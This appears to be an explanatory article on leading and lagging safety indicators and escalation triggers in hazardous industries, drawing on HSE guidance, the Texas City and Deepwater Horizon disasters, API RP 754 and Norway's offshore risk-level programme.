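# Leading and lagging indicators as triggers for safety escalation in hazardous technologies, from nuclear plants to AI

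## What are leading and lagging indicators, and what makes one a trigger?

In safety work, an indicator is a measurement that people treat as evidence of how likely a plant or machine is to cause an accident, which they cannot measure directly. A lagging indicator measures harm or loss that has already happened, such as deaths, injuries or releases of a toxic substance. A leading indicator measures the state of safeguards or conditions and should change before harm occurs. Examples include the number of overdue inspections and the share of alarms that fail when tested. Mazri noted in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (2024) that the terms come from economics, where a leading indicator supposedly anticipates a turning point in the economy.

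Operators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and more recently developers of AI systems, must choose what to measure and decide in advance which measurements will lead them to tighten oversight, stop work or declare an emergency.

### From a measurement to an action

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote with the chemical industry, gives a simple example. A company counts the overdue maintenance jobs on equipment that guards against major accidents, and sets a threshold (HSE calls it a "tolerance") at which a response is due. If the threshold is zero, one late job is a breach, while a higher threshold allows some slippage before senior managers hear of it. HSE wanted the management team to set the threshold, rather than the person whose work is being measured, because that choice determines when management steps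 in. One person collates the figures and raises the alarm when they pass the threshold. HSE saw little point in collecting the figures unless someone then followed up.

An escalation trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties a threshold or an observed event to a higher level of response. Someone takes a measurement, compares it with the threshold, and declares that the higher level now applies, and people then act on the declaration. An indicator supplies only the measurement. Fixing the rule in advance makes it harder for a tired supervisor to avoid the declaration by deciding that the gauge is probably faulty, or that a shutdown would cost too much on a mere suspicion.

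Escalation can also fail because there is no measurement to trigger it. *A literature review on safety performance indicators* (Bellamy and Sol, 2012) cites an analysis of Dutch chemical incidents from 2008 to 2010. In more than half of them, there was no signal that could have shown staff that the process had strayed from its normal state.

Some warnings are single unusual events. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, recalls an unusual cold-temperature incident at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, which the company should have treated as a warning of the explosion that followed, but did not. Such an event is called a precursor, meaning a small leak, a failed backup system or some other upset that could have developed into an accident. Precursors can be too rare and too ill-defined to make a useful statistic, so a trigger may name an event as well as a number,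 for example "Stop the unit if pipework freezes without explanation."

### One tank and its barriers

A closed tank at a storage site, being filled with flammable liquid from a ship, might have three safeguards. A level alarm sounds when the liquid passes a set height, so that an operator can stop the pump. If nobody stops it, the rising liquid compresses the vapour above it, and a relief valve opens to release the pressure before the tank bursts. If liquid escapes, a containment wall around the tank, called a bund, keeps it from spreading across the site.

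Each of these is a barrier, a physical or organisational safeguard that stands between a hazard and harm. The psychologist James Reason pictured barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, with a major accident happening when the holes in them line up. HSE based its guide on this model and warned that a serious failing in one critical barrier can be enough to cause a major accident. Engineers tend to use the word "barrier" only for physical things, according to *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues, 2019), while Reason's model also includes training, procedures and work permits. The wider sense is more useful for indicators because all the hardware on the tank depends on somebody maintaining it.

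An indicator can be both leading and lagging, depending on the event you compare it with. Suppose a maintenance crew skips an inspection in March, the relief valve has corroded shut by June, and an operator overfills the tank in September. For the maintenance manager, the stuck valve is a lagging indicator of maintenance that had been poor since March. For anyone worried about an explosion, it is a leading indicator, and finding it in June leaves three months to act before the overfill.

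*Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!* (Travers, 2016) applies this reasoning to earlier failures. Travers, who helped to write HSE's guide, describes a tank with a level gauge, a high-level alarm, a second alarm above it and an independent switch at the top. For Travers, filling succeeds if the liquid stays at the planned level. If it rises even slightly higher, without setting off any alarm, the filling system has already failed, because its designers intended it never to need the alarms. A near miss is therefore always a lagging sign that some barrier has failed, and Travers worries that managers who classify it as leading will dismiss it as good luck.

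### The dispute over the two words

By 2009 the meaning of "leading" and "lagging" was publicly disputed. Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, found that two influential documents used the terms inconsistently. One was HSE's guide, and the other was the Baker panel's report on BP's American refineries after the 2005 Texas City explosion.

The Baker panel at one point treated lagging indicators as measures of harm, but its examples included leaks and failed alarms that might have hurt nobody. It also faulted BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins thought the problem was instead that BP had relied on injury rates, which mostly reflect falls, trips and vehicle accidents. Such rates concern personal safety and reveal little about the control of explosive processes. The panel's own most prominent proposal was also a strongly lagging measure, a combined count of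 fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries.

The problem with HSE's guide is subtler. Hopkins sorted its indicators into measures of safety activity, failures that testing reveals, and failures in use, and showed that the guide labels them as leading or lagging in three different ways. Here is how each applies to the relief valve.

| Kind of measure | Relief-valve example | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | Leading as input, lagging as outcome |
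|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety activity | Share of valve tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Failures that testing reveals | Share of valves that stick when tested | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Failures in use | Valves that stick when pressure rises | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins saw little value in fixing the definitions. Companies should choose measures that show whether their controls work, and whether a measure is called leading or lagging is "ultimately of little consequence". Hopkins ranked failures of controls in use as the best measure, provided they occur often enough to form a rate. Where they are too rare, a company should measure earlier events, going back only as far as it must to find something it can count. How far back depends on scale, which Hopkins called the zoom effect. A whole industry may have enough deaths each year for a meaningful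 fatality rate, while a single site goes many years without a death. Hopkins trusted counts of safety activity least, because a manager can, in good conscience, raise the number of people trained by shortening the course.

*Safety Science* devoted a special issue to the paper, and Mazri has grouped the replies. Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson defended the distinction but disagreed about what it meant. Kjellén took leading indicators to track changes in an organisation that could raise or lower the risk. Hudson wanted to know how threats to each barrier relate to consequences, so that managers could act in advance. Hale, Dyreborg and Ericson held that the same indicator can lead or lag depending on how people use it. Woods, Zwetsloot and Wreathall, whose reply was titled "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!", preferred to move on to other questions, such as whether organisations learn anything from their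 indicators.

According to Bellamy and Sol's summary, Grote argued in 2009 that no set of indicators can predict safety without sound knowledge of cause and effect. Companies often lack that knowledge, which may be the real difficulty. Webb described a team that instead asked workers what made them uncomfortable about process safety, and accepted an answer only if the worker could say how it had created a risk in their own experience. Bellamy and Sol thought this was a fair substitute for a model of cause and effect.

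In a closing reply, Hopkins divided the field into relativists, who define leading and lagging separately for each barrier, as HSE did, and absolutists, who define them by one fixed event. Absolutists usually use a "bowtie", a diagram with causes on the left, the loss of control at the knot and consequences on the right. As Bayramova, Edwards and colleagues (2024) describe this convention, leading indicators give information from before the loss of control and lagging indicators record its outcomes. Hopkins objected that people could not agree where the left side ended. Mazri went further and concluded that whether a measure is leading or lagging depends on how an organisation uses it, not on the measure itself.

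Hopkins seems to be right about the labels, and the stuck valve example supports his view. But anyone designing a trigger still has to consider the order of events, because every response takes time. Operators who learn in June that the valve is stuck can order a new one, but if they don't find out until September, when the tank is already overfull, they can only evacuate. The simplest solution is to define leading and lagging relative to harm. Deaths, injuries and releases are then lagging indicators, and measures of the state of the barriers are leading indicators, including a count of valves that stuck without anything worse happening.

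### Months or minutes

People who argue about indicators often have different kinds of trigger in mind. A slow trigger leads to tighter oversight over weeks or months, such as more inspections, a management review, or a visit from the regulator. A fast trigger leads to an emergency declaration within minutes.

HSE's overdue-maintenance threshold is a slow trigger, as is the guide's advice that problems in one control system should set off a wider review. Bellamy and Sol cite a survey of nuclear regulators, which found that they used indicators chiefly to judge how well operators were performing, decide where to send their own staff and communicate about safety, none of which happens in minutes. Vinnem proposed panels for offshore oil and gas installations that would show test results for barriers such as pressure safety valves and emergency shutdown valves. Staff would update the results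 every three or six months and average them over the past twelve. One sticking valve barely moves such an average, which suits a slow trigger meant to show whether a whole maintenance programme is slipping.

The alarms on the tank are fast triggers. If the level passes the highest mark while the pump is running, there is no time to wait for a twelve-month average, so one reading must be enough to start the response at once. HSE's list of responses for a storage site includes raising the alarm, shutting down and isolating the plant, starting the fire pumps, warning the ship and the neighbours, and evacuating. Nuclear plants work in the same way, with graded emergency classes that in the United States run from Unusual Event to General Emergency.

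The same fault can count toward a trigger for inspection or a trigger for emergency action. A relief valve that sticks during a routine test belongs in the quarterly figures, but one that sticks while pressure is climbing in a full tank is grounds for clearing the site. Confusing the two kinds of trigger leads to bad arguments. Overdue maintenance wouldn't justify evacuating a town, but it may still justify an inspection, so critics are wrong to reject it as an indicator on that basis. Likewise, a good emergency alarm doesn't show that anyone is monitoring the slow decay of the equipment behind it.

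Either kind of trigger can fail in two ways. A false alarm is an escalation without real danger. A missed alarm is a real danger that sets off no escalation, and a warning that comes too late to act on is effectively a missed alarm too. If the tank's alarm is set at 85% of its height, a slightly oversized delivery will halt a ship unnecessarily. If it is set at 98% and the pump is fast, the operator may have no time to reach the valve. Moving the alarm level makes one error less likely and the other more likely, and only a better or additional measurement can reduce both. A false alarm from a slow trigger leads to some meetings and perhaps an inspection, while one from a fast trigger can lead to a shutdown or an evacuation. HSE assumed that companies would at first set some thresholds too strictly and others too leniently, and told them to review the values periodically.

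### One lagging measure or several leading signals

Regulators tend to ask for both kinds of indicator. HSE's worked example pairs one lagging indicator with one or two leading ones for each control system, and the Norwegian offshore regulator's guidelines, as quoted in Havtil's *Indicator blues*, call for indicators that are both "proactive and reactive". Still, the arguments for using only leading or only lagging indicators each rest on a consistent idea of what counts as evidence.

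Those who favor lagging indicators would watch one measure of harm and escalate when it passes a stated level. Harm is what everyone is trying to prevent, and a death or a large release is hard to explain away. Injury rates also have widely accepted formulas and can be compared across industries, according to *Health and Safety Programs* from CCOHS, Canada's national occupational safety centre. Hopkins makes the strongest argument for this side with the example of Chinese coal mines, where, by the paper's figure, well over 10,000 miners were dying each year. If the mines doubled their safety audits and the death rate did not change, nobody should say that safety had improved, whatever the leading indicators showed. A defender of this position would add that some safeguard is always slightly out of order, so escalating on signs of weakness would mean escalating all the time.

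The opposing rule is to watch several barriers and escalate when enough of them show signs of weakening, before anyone is hurt. This rule follows from the Swiss cheese model. If a major accident usually requires several barriers to fail together, the separate failures can be found beforehand, but no single measure will cover them all. HSE argued that chance often decides whether a failure ends in a minor upset or a catastrophe, so a clean record may just be luck, and that a major accident is too late for a company to discover its weaknesses. Under this rule, a skipped inspection, a relief valve that sticks in testing and a level alarm that fails to sound are together reason enough to stop filling the tank.

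## How much can a record of past accidents tell?

Many companies and regulators have judged safety by one measure of past harm, usually the injury rate. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, included the country's onshore and offshore safety regulators among them in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

### The case for counting harm

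The injury rate is easy to calculate. Drilling companies add deaths to injuries that needed more than first aid, multiply by 200,000 and divide by the total hours worked. A hundred full-time workers work roughly 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 0.85 means a little under one such case per hundred workers per year. Standard measures are easier to compare between sites than measures tailored to one plant, as Azizi wrote in CEP (2016), a chemical engineers' magazine, but they may miss the hazards that matter most at a particular plant.

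The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator for most American workplaces, began collecting injury data from individual sites in the 1990s. In its 2007 report on the Texas City refinery, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) accepted that these data helped OSHA choose where to inspect.

Companies have also objected to the cost of collecting incident data. The federal offshore regulator once proposed to collect data on a wider range of incidents to track trends in leading and lagging indicators. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the industry complained about the expense, the White House budget office agreed, and the regulator dropped the plan.

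Harm is also easier to prove than poor maintenance, which matters a lot when the response is expensive and likely to end in court. Some AI laws likewise impose duties once harm has happened. Hopkins adds in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that a manager who wants to understate equipment failure rates has to be dishonest. False alarms should be rare too, since a fatal fire shows that the danger was real.

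Even for a count of harm, someone has to decide what to include. Hopkins describes how the Baker panel defined a "fire" for its proposed count of accidents. The definition covered soot inside a distillation tower and a shorted 120-volt switch, but not a fire in an office rubbish bin.

### Two celebrated injury records

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid in one tower was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed about 8 feet. The tower overflowed into a drum with an open vent stack, which had no flare to burn off what escaped. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). Contract workers had just returned to their trailers near the unit from a lunch celebrating the site's injury record, according to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators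 Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012).

Texas City's rate of recordable injuries was a third of the industry average. BP's executives had used this rate as a kind of trigger. The company's head of safety for refining told CSB that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved.

Other figures suggested the opposite. Losses of containment, meaning leaks and spills from equipment, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three workers died at the site in 2004, bringing the total since 1974 to 23. As Hopkins points out, OSHA's injury rate excludes deaths, so the site could still pay safety bonuses in a year when three workers died. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

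The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety, the control of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Improving rates gave BP false confidence that its process safety was acceptable. The panel noted that other companies also used injury rates this way. Its charter excluded the causes of the explosion, so the finding concerns how BP judged its own safety. The evidence that this judgement affected a decision comes from the CSB's interview.

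After an explosion at a Phillips chemical plant killed 23 workers in 1989, OSHA told the president that it needed a way other than industry injury rates to choose which plants to inspect. Yet CSB found that between 1995 and the Texas City explosion, federal OSHA made no planned visits to oil refineries under its comprehensive process-safety inspection programme, while state agencies made six.

At Texas City, BP chose the one measure of harm that was improving. A trigger tied to deaths or leaks, which are also lagging measures, could have brought the executives in.

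The second disaster is stronger evidence against lagging measures. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven people died and 17 were injured. CSB reported that executives were on board that day partly to celebrate the rig's excellent injury rate. According to Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*, the rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

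Transocean as a whole was doing worse than the rig. By October 2009 it had missed all five of its safety targets for the year, with four deaths against a target of zero and an injury rate of 0.85 against a ceiling of 0.82. But it was meeting the environmental target in the same list, which was the measure closest in kind to a blowout, with 18 major losses of containment against a limit of 25.

Steven Newman, Transocean's president, had doubts about these numbers before the accident. In September 2009 he told senior managers that even the company's supposed leading indicators were "all just different incident metrics" and did nothing to prevent accidents. But Transocean based 20% of senior managers' bonuses on safety, which it measured by injuries and dropped objects. The offshore regulator had helped to give BP and Transocean 15 safety awards, on criteria that Insurance Journal describes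 as centred on personal safety.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, drew accidents as a triangle, with 300 harmless accidents and 29 minor injuries beneath each major injury. Later versions are known as the accident pyramid. If the same causes produce accidents at every level, then a rise in minor accidents is a warning of major ones, and a company that reduces the minor ones will have fewer disasters. CEP gives a modern version of the idea, that a more serious event may be close when minor events become more frequent. The industry's tiers of process safety indicators are based on this reasoning.

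The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) compiled a list of cases against using injury records to judge the risk of a major accident. The Phillips plant had operated for several million working hours without a lost-time injury before the 1989 explosion. Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before a heat exchanger burst in 2010 and killed seven workers. CITGO's refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, won the same award for its injury rate in 2009, the year it had a major fire and released hydrofluoric acid.

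These cases show that a plant with few injuries can still explode. They can't show that injury rates tell us nothing about the risk of explosions, because CSB picked plants that had already had serious accidents. If most refineries have low injury rates, most refineries that explode will have them too. A fair test would include plants that never exploded and compare how often explosions happen at plants with low and high injury rates.

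Comparing countries avoids that problem but introduces another. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill noted that the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries, but the lowest reporting of injuries. This seems to contradict the pyramid, in which more deaths go with more injuries. The commission suspected that American companies were underreporting injuries, which is plausible, since a sprained wrist is much easier to hide than a death. Either way, ranking the countries by reported injuries would have made the United States look the safest, despite its death rate.

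A plant's injury count can fall while its risk of a major accident rises, even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose a plant has 100 injuries a year, 98 from falls and vehicles and two from leaks of hot or toxic material. The managers buy better ladders and enforce speed limits, which halves the 98 to 49. But they let the pipework corrode, and the two become four. Total injuries drop from 100 to 53, even though injuries from leaks, the hazard that could destroy the plant, have doubled.

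Managers also have reasons to focus on individual injuries. Shortly before the explosion, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees at Texas City and interviewed 112. According to the CSB, the consultants reported that managers watched individual injuries closely because these counted against them while they were in the job. They said savings on equipment were easier to accept because the consequences might come later, under a different manager. Missing safety glasses are also easier to see than a seized relief valve.

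Andrew Hale, a safety scientist whom Hopkins cites, thought that many commentators had misread Heinrich's triangle as meaning that minor accidents are precursors of major ones. Minor accidents are a better guide to major ones when both involve the same hazard. At Texas City, an overfilled tower elsewhere in the same unit had released a cloud of vapour in February 1994 through relief valves that opened into the drum and stack. At Anacortes, staff had come to treat hazardous leaks as normal.

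The Deepwater Horizon blowout also had precursors. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reported that in December 2009 oil and gas flowed up a well onto another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, without causing a disaster. Transocean did not share its advisory about the incident with the Deepwater Horizon's crew. On 8 March 2010 that crew was slow to respond to signs of a "kick", an unplanned flow of oil or gas into the well. According to the CSB, BP investigated only the geology, aiming to lose less drilling time.

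Investigators found these events by looking backwards from a catastrophe, and many kicks and overfilled towers do not lead to one. Still, a small kick and a blowout begin in the same way and differ in how many barriers hold. That is a physical reason to expect a link between them, whereas a fall on the stairs has no such connection to a blowout.

### Counting the disasters themselves

Major accidents are so rare that counting them directly has limited use as a lagging measure.

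Suppose an operator has 20 similar plants, and a well-run plant has one major accident per 1,000 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant running for one year). In a decade the 20 plants run for 200 plant-years, so the operator should expect 0.2 accidents. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is e^(−0.2), or 0.82. If maintenance has worsened at every plant and the true rate is five times higher, the expected number rises to one, and the chance of a decade without an accident falls to e^(−1), or 0.37.

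A clean decade is therefore only 2.2 times as likely for the good operator as for the bad one. A regulator who initially thought the two rates equally probable should be only about 69% confident in the lower one after such a decade.

| True rate per 1,000 plant-years | Accidents expected in 200 plant-years | Chance of none | Chance of one or more | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
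| 5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The bottom row gives the upper limit that a decade without accidents places on the accident rate, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the probability of 200 plant-years without an accident would be just 5%. The limit is about 3/200, or 15 per 1,000 plant-years, which is 15 times the rate of a well-run plant. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after no events in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

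To lower the bound to one accident per 1,000 plant-years, the operator would need 3,000 plant-years without an accident, which would take its 20 plants 150 years. Even if the plants really had that rate, they would average three accidents in that time and have only a 5% chance of having none.

The table also shows that lagging triggers don't always have a low rate of false alarms. If the regulator tightens oversight after the first major accident, it will do so in 18% of decades for an operator whose plants are very safe, and it will miss the bad operator in 37% of decades. If it waits for a second accident, false alarms become very rare, but it misses the bad operator in 74% of decades.

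After Deepwater Horizon, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's trade association, objected that a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported. If we only count accidents, this is partly right, because one accident is weak evidence about an industry's overall safety. For the same reason, the industry's years without a major accident were weak evidence that it was safe. But investigators had much more evidence than the accident count, since they could trace which barriers had failed and ask whether other companies relied on the same ones.

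All these calculations assume a constant accident rate, which makes the record seem more informative than it is. An internal study at Texas City found that capital spending had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000, so the refinery that had a quiet year in the early 1990s was in different condition from the one that exploded. The Baker panel warned that time without an accident can itself make staff complacent, as they "forget to be afraid" and forget what their safeguards are for.

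### Where a lagging measure works

A change in the accident rate is much easier to detect when events are common. Suppose a plant normally expects 12 events of some kind in a given period and sets a threshold of 19 to detect a doubling of the rate. It will reach the threshold about 4% of the time by chance alone, and about 87% of the time if the rate has doubled. At Texas City's rate of 399 losses of containment a year, 12 events take 11 days. The 20 plants in the table, at one major accident per 1,000 plant-years, would take 600 years to have 12.

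Real leak counts are less regular than this, because leaks come in clusters and because a site that starts to report honestly will seem to get worse. Even so, random variation would typically move a count of about 400 by about 20, and the count at Texas City rose by 208. Better reporting is an unlikely explanation, since staff were keeping incidents quiet for fear of the consequences, according to the site's own business plan. Leaks would have made a good lagging trigger there because they were frequent and involved the hazard that BP needed to worry about.

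The zoom effect Hopkins described follows from the same arithmetic. In a national industry with 10,000 deaths a year, chance would typically change the count by only about 1%, so a regulator could detect a modest improvement within a year.

Even when harm is frequent, counting cases helps only if there is time to respond before much more harm is done. Suppose workers on a solvent line begin to get rashes. Their employer can count the cases, change the gloves and see within weeks whether the number falls, and few people will suffer lasting harm in the meantime. A lagging measure works here because the harm appears early and grows gradually. Asbestos, by contrast, can take decades to cause disease, so a count of deaths today reflects what people breathed long ago. An employer who waits for those deaths before acting will have exposed a whole generation of workers.

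Whether the damage can be undone also matters. BP recorded eight oil spills from its own operations in the Gulf in 2009, all smaller than 100 barrels, according to the CSB. A company can usually clean up a spill of that size, replace the failed hose or valve, and check next year's count to see whether the repair worked, so it could sensibly wait for a few such spills before ordering a wider review. Waiting for a few blowouts would not be sensible, because the first one on the Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people and destroyed the rig.

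## Do leading indicators predict major accidents?

Major accidents are too rare for operators to judge safety by counting them, so operators track earlier signs that they hope will worsen before a major accident. Britain's HSE and the American oil industry each drew up a scheme for choosing these indicators. Norway has gathered 25 years of offshore data on leaks, valve tests and workers' opinions, and research there suggests that such indicators predict leaks to some extent. There is much less evidence that they predict major accidents.

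### Starting from the safeguard or from the event

HSE wrote its guide, HSG254, after an investigation of major incidents at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do will normally have done enough to comply with the law. A company first lists what could go wrong and the control systems, such as inspection, maintenance or work permits, that prevent it. For each critical system, managers write down the outcome they want and choose a lagging indicator that shows when they have failed to achieve it. They then identify the actions needed to produce that outcome and choose a leading indicator to check that people are doing them. HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance". HSE counts near misses in which an important control failed as lagging indicators.

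*Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2016) applies the method to a tank of flammable liquid. A controller regulates the level, and a separate switch cuts off the flow if the liquid rises too high. The lagging indicator is the number of overfills and near-overfills caused by one of these devices failing. The leading indicator is the share of overfill devices that pass inspection.

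Having both figures helps managers find out what is wrong. If every switch passes its test and the tank still overfills, either the tests are poor or the problem is in something nobody is testing. If switches keep failing their tests but the tank has never overfilled, the company has probably been lucky.

The American scheme classifies events by how severe they were. In 2007, after Texas City, the CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers union write a standard together, according to the account Keim gave on API's behalf in *Process Safety Indicators for Major Accident Prevention* (2012). The result was API's *Recommended Practice 754* (RP 754), which sorts indicators into four tiers. API published the fourth edition in August (API, 2026). The definitions and thresholds below date from 2021, when API revised the standard with the Center for Chemical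 Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body within AIChE. They appear in CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022).

| Tier | What belongs in it | Propane leaking outdoors | Who defines the measure | Who sees the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A death or an injury that keeps someone off work; an official evacuation of neighbours; fire damage of $100,000 or more; a large release | 500 kg or more within an hour | API | The public |
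| 2 | A lesser injury that the company must record; fire damage from $2,500 to $100,000; a smaller release | 50 to 500 kg within an hour | API | The public |
| 3 | Relief valves opening, automatic shutdowns, failed equipment tests, readings outside safe limits, minor leaks | Less than 50 kg within an hour | The company | The company, sometimes its neighbours |
| 4 | Work that keeps safeguards sound, such as audits, training and inspections done on time | No leak needed | The company | The company, sometimes its neighbours |

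The Tier 1 threshold is 5 kg for the substances most toxic to breathe, 1,000 kg for many highly flammable liquids, and 2,000 kg for liquids that catch fire less easily. The indoor threshold is a tenth of the outdoor one. The process must also have contributed to the harm, so a fall from a ladder counts only if something like a chemical release caused it.

A release's tier depends on its duration as well as its weight. A leak of 600 kg of propane in an hour is in Tier 1, but the same amount escaping steadily over two hours is in Tier 2. CCPS tells companies to assume one hour when they don't know how long a release lasted. Otherwise, a manager who found a spill in the morning could move it down a tier by assuming it had leaked slowly all night.

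Tier 1 events also get points for severity, on a scale that triples at each step. An employee's death scores 9 and several deaths score 27. An event can score in five categories, including damage from fire and harm to wildlife, so the highest possible total is 135.

Any such count depends on how the committee defines the events. In 2021 API and CCPS moved outdoor spills of strong acids out of Tier 1, because spills of corrosives had tended to cause less damage than toxic or flammable releases. CCPS acknowledged that companies might now report fewer events even if they spilled just as much acid. If a regulator had based a trigger on Tier 1 counts, the change would have made the trigger harder to set off unless the regulator adjusted it that year.

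### Comparable figures or early ones

API standardised the two upper tiers so that companies could compare themselves. Each calculates its Tier 1 event rate in the same way as an injury rate. CCPS considers the two lower tiers too site-specific for such comparisons, with some justification. A refinery with 900 relief valves on dirty, high-pressure lines will have more of them open than a small plant with 40, even if both are equally well run. Percentages don't fully solve the problem, because a site that tests its valves more strictly will find more faulty ones and could come last if a regulator published the results in a league table.

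HSE's objection that records of failure come too late can be applied to the upper tiers. Labour unions had a different objection to the American scheme. According to the CSB, the Steelworkers left the drafting committee in August 2009 because they thought its membership was unbalanced. Keim listed two other unions as leaving the same day. API finished the standard without the unions.

The CSB had asked that companies nationwide publicly report both leading and lagging indicators. API chose only Tiers 1 and 2 for public reporting, and both record harm or releases. CCPS argues that Tier 2 events can act as leading indicators for Tier 1, which is a partial defence. A 60 kg propane leak may well come before a 600 kg one, but it is already a release.

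The CSB judged the standard fairly favorably. ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators* reported that the board welcomed the inclusion of contractors' incidents and working hours. The board accepted in its *Status Change Summary* that the standard identified both leading and lagging indicators, but regretted that no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups had helped to draft it.

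As a result, outsiders can compare companies only on events that have already happened, while information about early signs stays within each company. A regulator that wants to escalate based on the condition of a site's safety barriers has to collect the test results itself, as Norway's regulator does.

### Norway's 25 years of counting

Major accidents killed more than 170 people in Norway's offshore industry between 1970 and 1985. By the late 1990s, unions claimed that safety was as bad as in the 1970s, while company managers said it had never been better. To settle the argument, the offshore regulator, now called Havtil, started a programme called RNNP, which has reported every year since 2001. Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, recalls that both sides quickly accepted its figures. Vinnem helped design the programme, so the account is sympathetic, but it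 also criticises what came later.

Each year companies report precursors, such as hydrocarbon leaks above 0.1 kg per second, kicks in wells, ships on a collision course and structural damage. Analysts give each one a weight, which is the number of deaths they would expect from an event of that kind on that type of installation. They add up the weights and divide by the hours worked:

index = (sum of the weights of all precursors) ÷ (hours worked)

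Suppose one year has ten small leaks, each with a weight of 0.01, and one serious kick with a weight of 0.5. The total is 0.6 expected deaths, and five-sixths of it comes from the kick. If the next year has no such kick, the index drops sharply even if safety has not improved. For this reason, Havtil looks at three-year averages.

The number of precursors fell from about 100 a year in the early 2000s to just under 40 by 2013, then stopped falling. It dropped to 26 in 2023, and Vinnem wondered whether the drop would last. The count rose to 32 in both 2024 and 2025 (Havtil, 2026). The 2023 drop was not strong evidence of progress, because chance alone would typically move a count of about 38 by six in either direction.

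Havtil also collects the results of barrier tests. The industry's own norm for each type of equipment is usually a failure rate of 1% or 2%. In 2025 the average failure rate was above the norm for three types: the valves that release pressure in an emergency, the valves that start the fire sprinklers, and the shutdown valves on the pipes that carry oil and gas up to the platform. Fire detectors met their 1% norm on average but not at three installations, so a national average can hide problems on individual platforms.

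The programme's indicators sometimes move in opposite directions. From 2024 to 2025, the weighted index of precursors fell slightly, while the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled. More than 40% of workers told Havtil that poor maintenance had made their workplace less safe, although their answers were a little better than in 2023. After Deepwater Horizon, Norway's oil industry association suggested the maintenance backlog for safety-critical equipment as a possible leading indicator, as the CSB noted in questions to the association.

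In 2025 the precursor index suggested that a regulator could relax, but the backlog was a reason to send inspectors. Both indicators could be accurate, because a valve left unserviced this year may not stick until the year after next. Havtil's data can't show which better predicts a major accident, because by Havtil's definition there has been none on a Norwegian offshore installation since 1990. A wave did kill one worker on a rig in 2015, and helicopter crashes, which Havtil counts separately, have killed others. The weights in the index are therefore informed estimates with almost no disasters to check them against, a problem that any effective safety programme will face.

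Single companies are hard to judge because, according to Vinnem, there are too few precursors to calculate a meaningful index for each operator. Barrier tests are numerous enough to calculate one, which is a practical reason to prefer them for a trigger aimed at one company.

### Tests against leaks and close calls

Researchers have mostly tested leading indicators against leaks, which are frequent enough to study and can start a major accident. After several earlier attempts to find a pattern had been inconclusive, *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)* (Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues, 2010) used linear regression on Norway's national data. It found a significant correlation between the number of leaks and the "safety climate", meaning workers' survey answers about how safety is handled at their workplace.

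Kongsvik and colleagues, in *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011), used safety climate scores based on answers from 2,188 employees of one oil and gas company, working on 28 offshore installations. They compared these scores with the leaks on each installation over the following 12 months. Installations with worse scores had more leaks, and the scores accounted for more of the variation in leaks than technical measurements of the equipment did.

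The same safety climate scores also correlated with leaks in the 12 months before the survey. Perhaps a poor safety climate causes leaks, or perhaps a year of leaks lowers workers' opinion of safety. Or some installations may be old and badly run, which could produce both poor scores and leaks every year. The cause may not matter much for a trigger, since a regulator can send inspectors to a badly run platform without knowing why it is badly run. But if the survey only identifies platforms that leaked last year, the regulator could just use last year's leak records. A stricter test would compare installations that had the same number of leaks last year to see whether those with worse scores later have more.

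The study also has only 28 cases to compare, rather than 2,188, because it counts leaks by installation. With 28 cases, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to pass the usual test of significance, so the study could easily fail to detect a weaker but real one.

Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, looked at survey results from three Norwegian installations before each had a major close call. Only one of the three had scored below the industry average a year earlier. The trends over time were so slight that the researchers doubted whether managers would have acted on them. They called the results inconclusive, which is fair for three cases. We also can't tell from the study how often the survey would have raised a false alarm at other installations.

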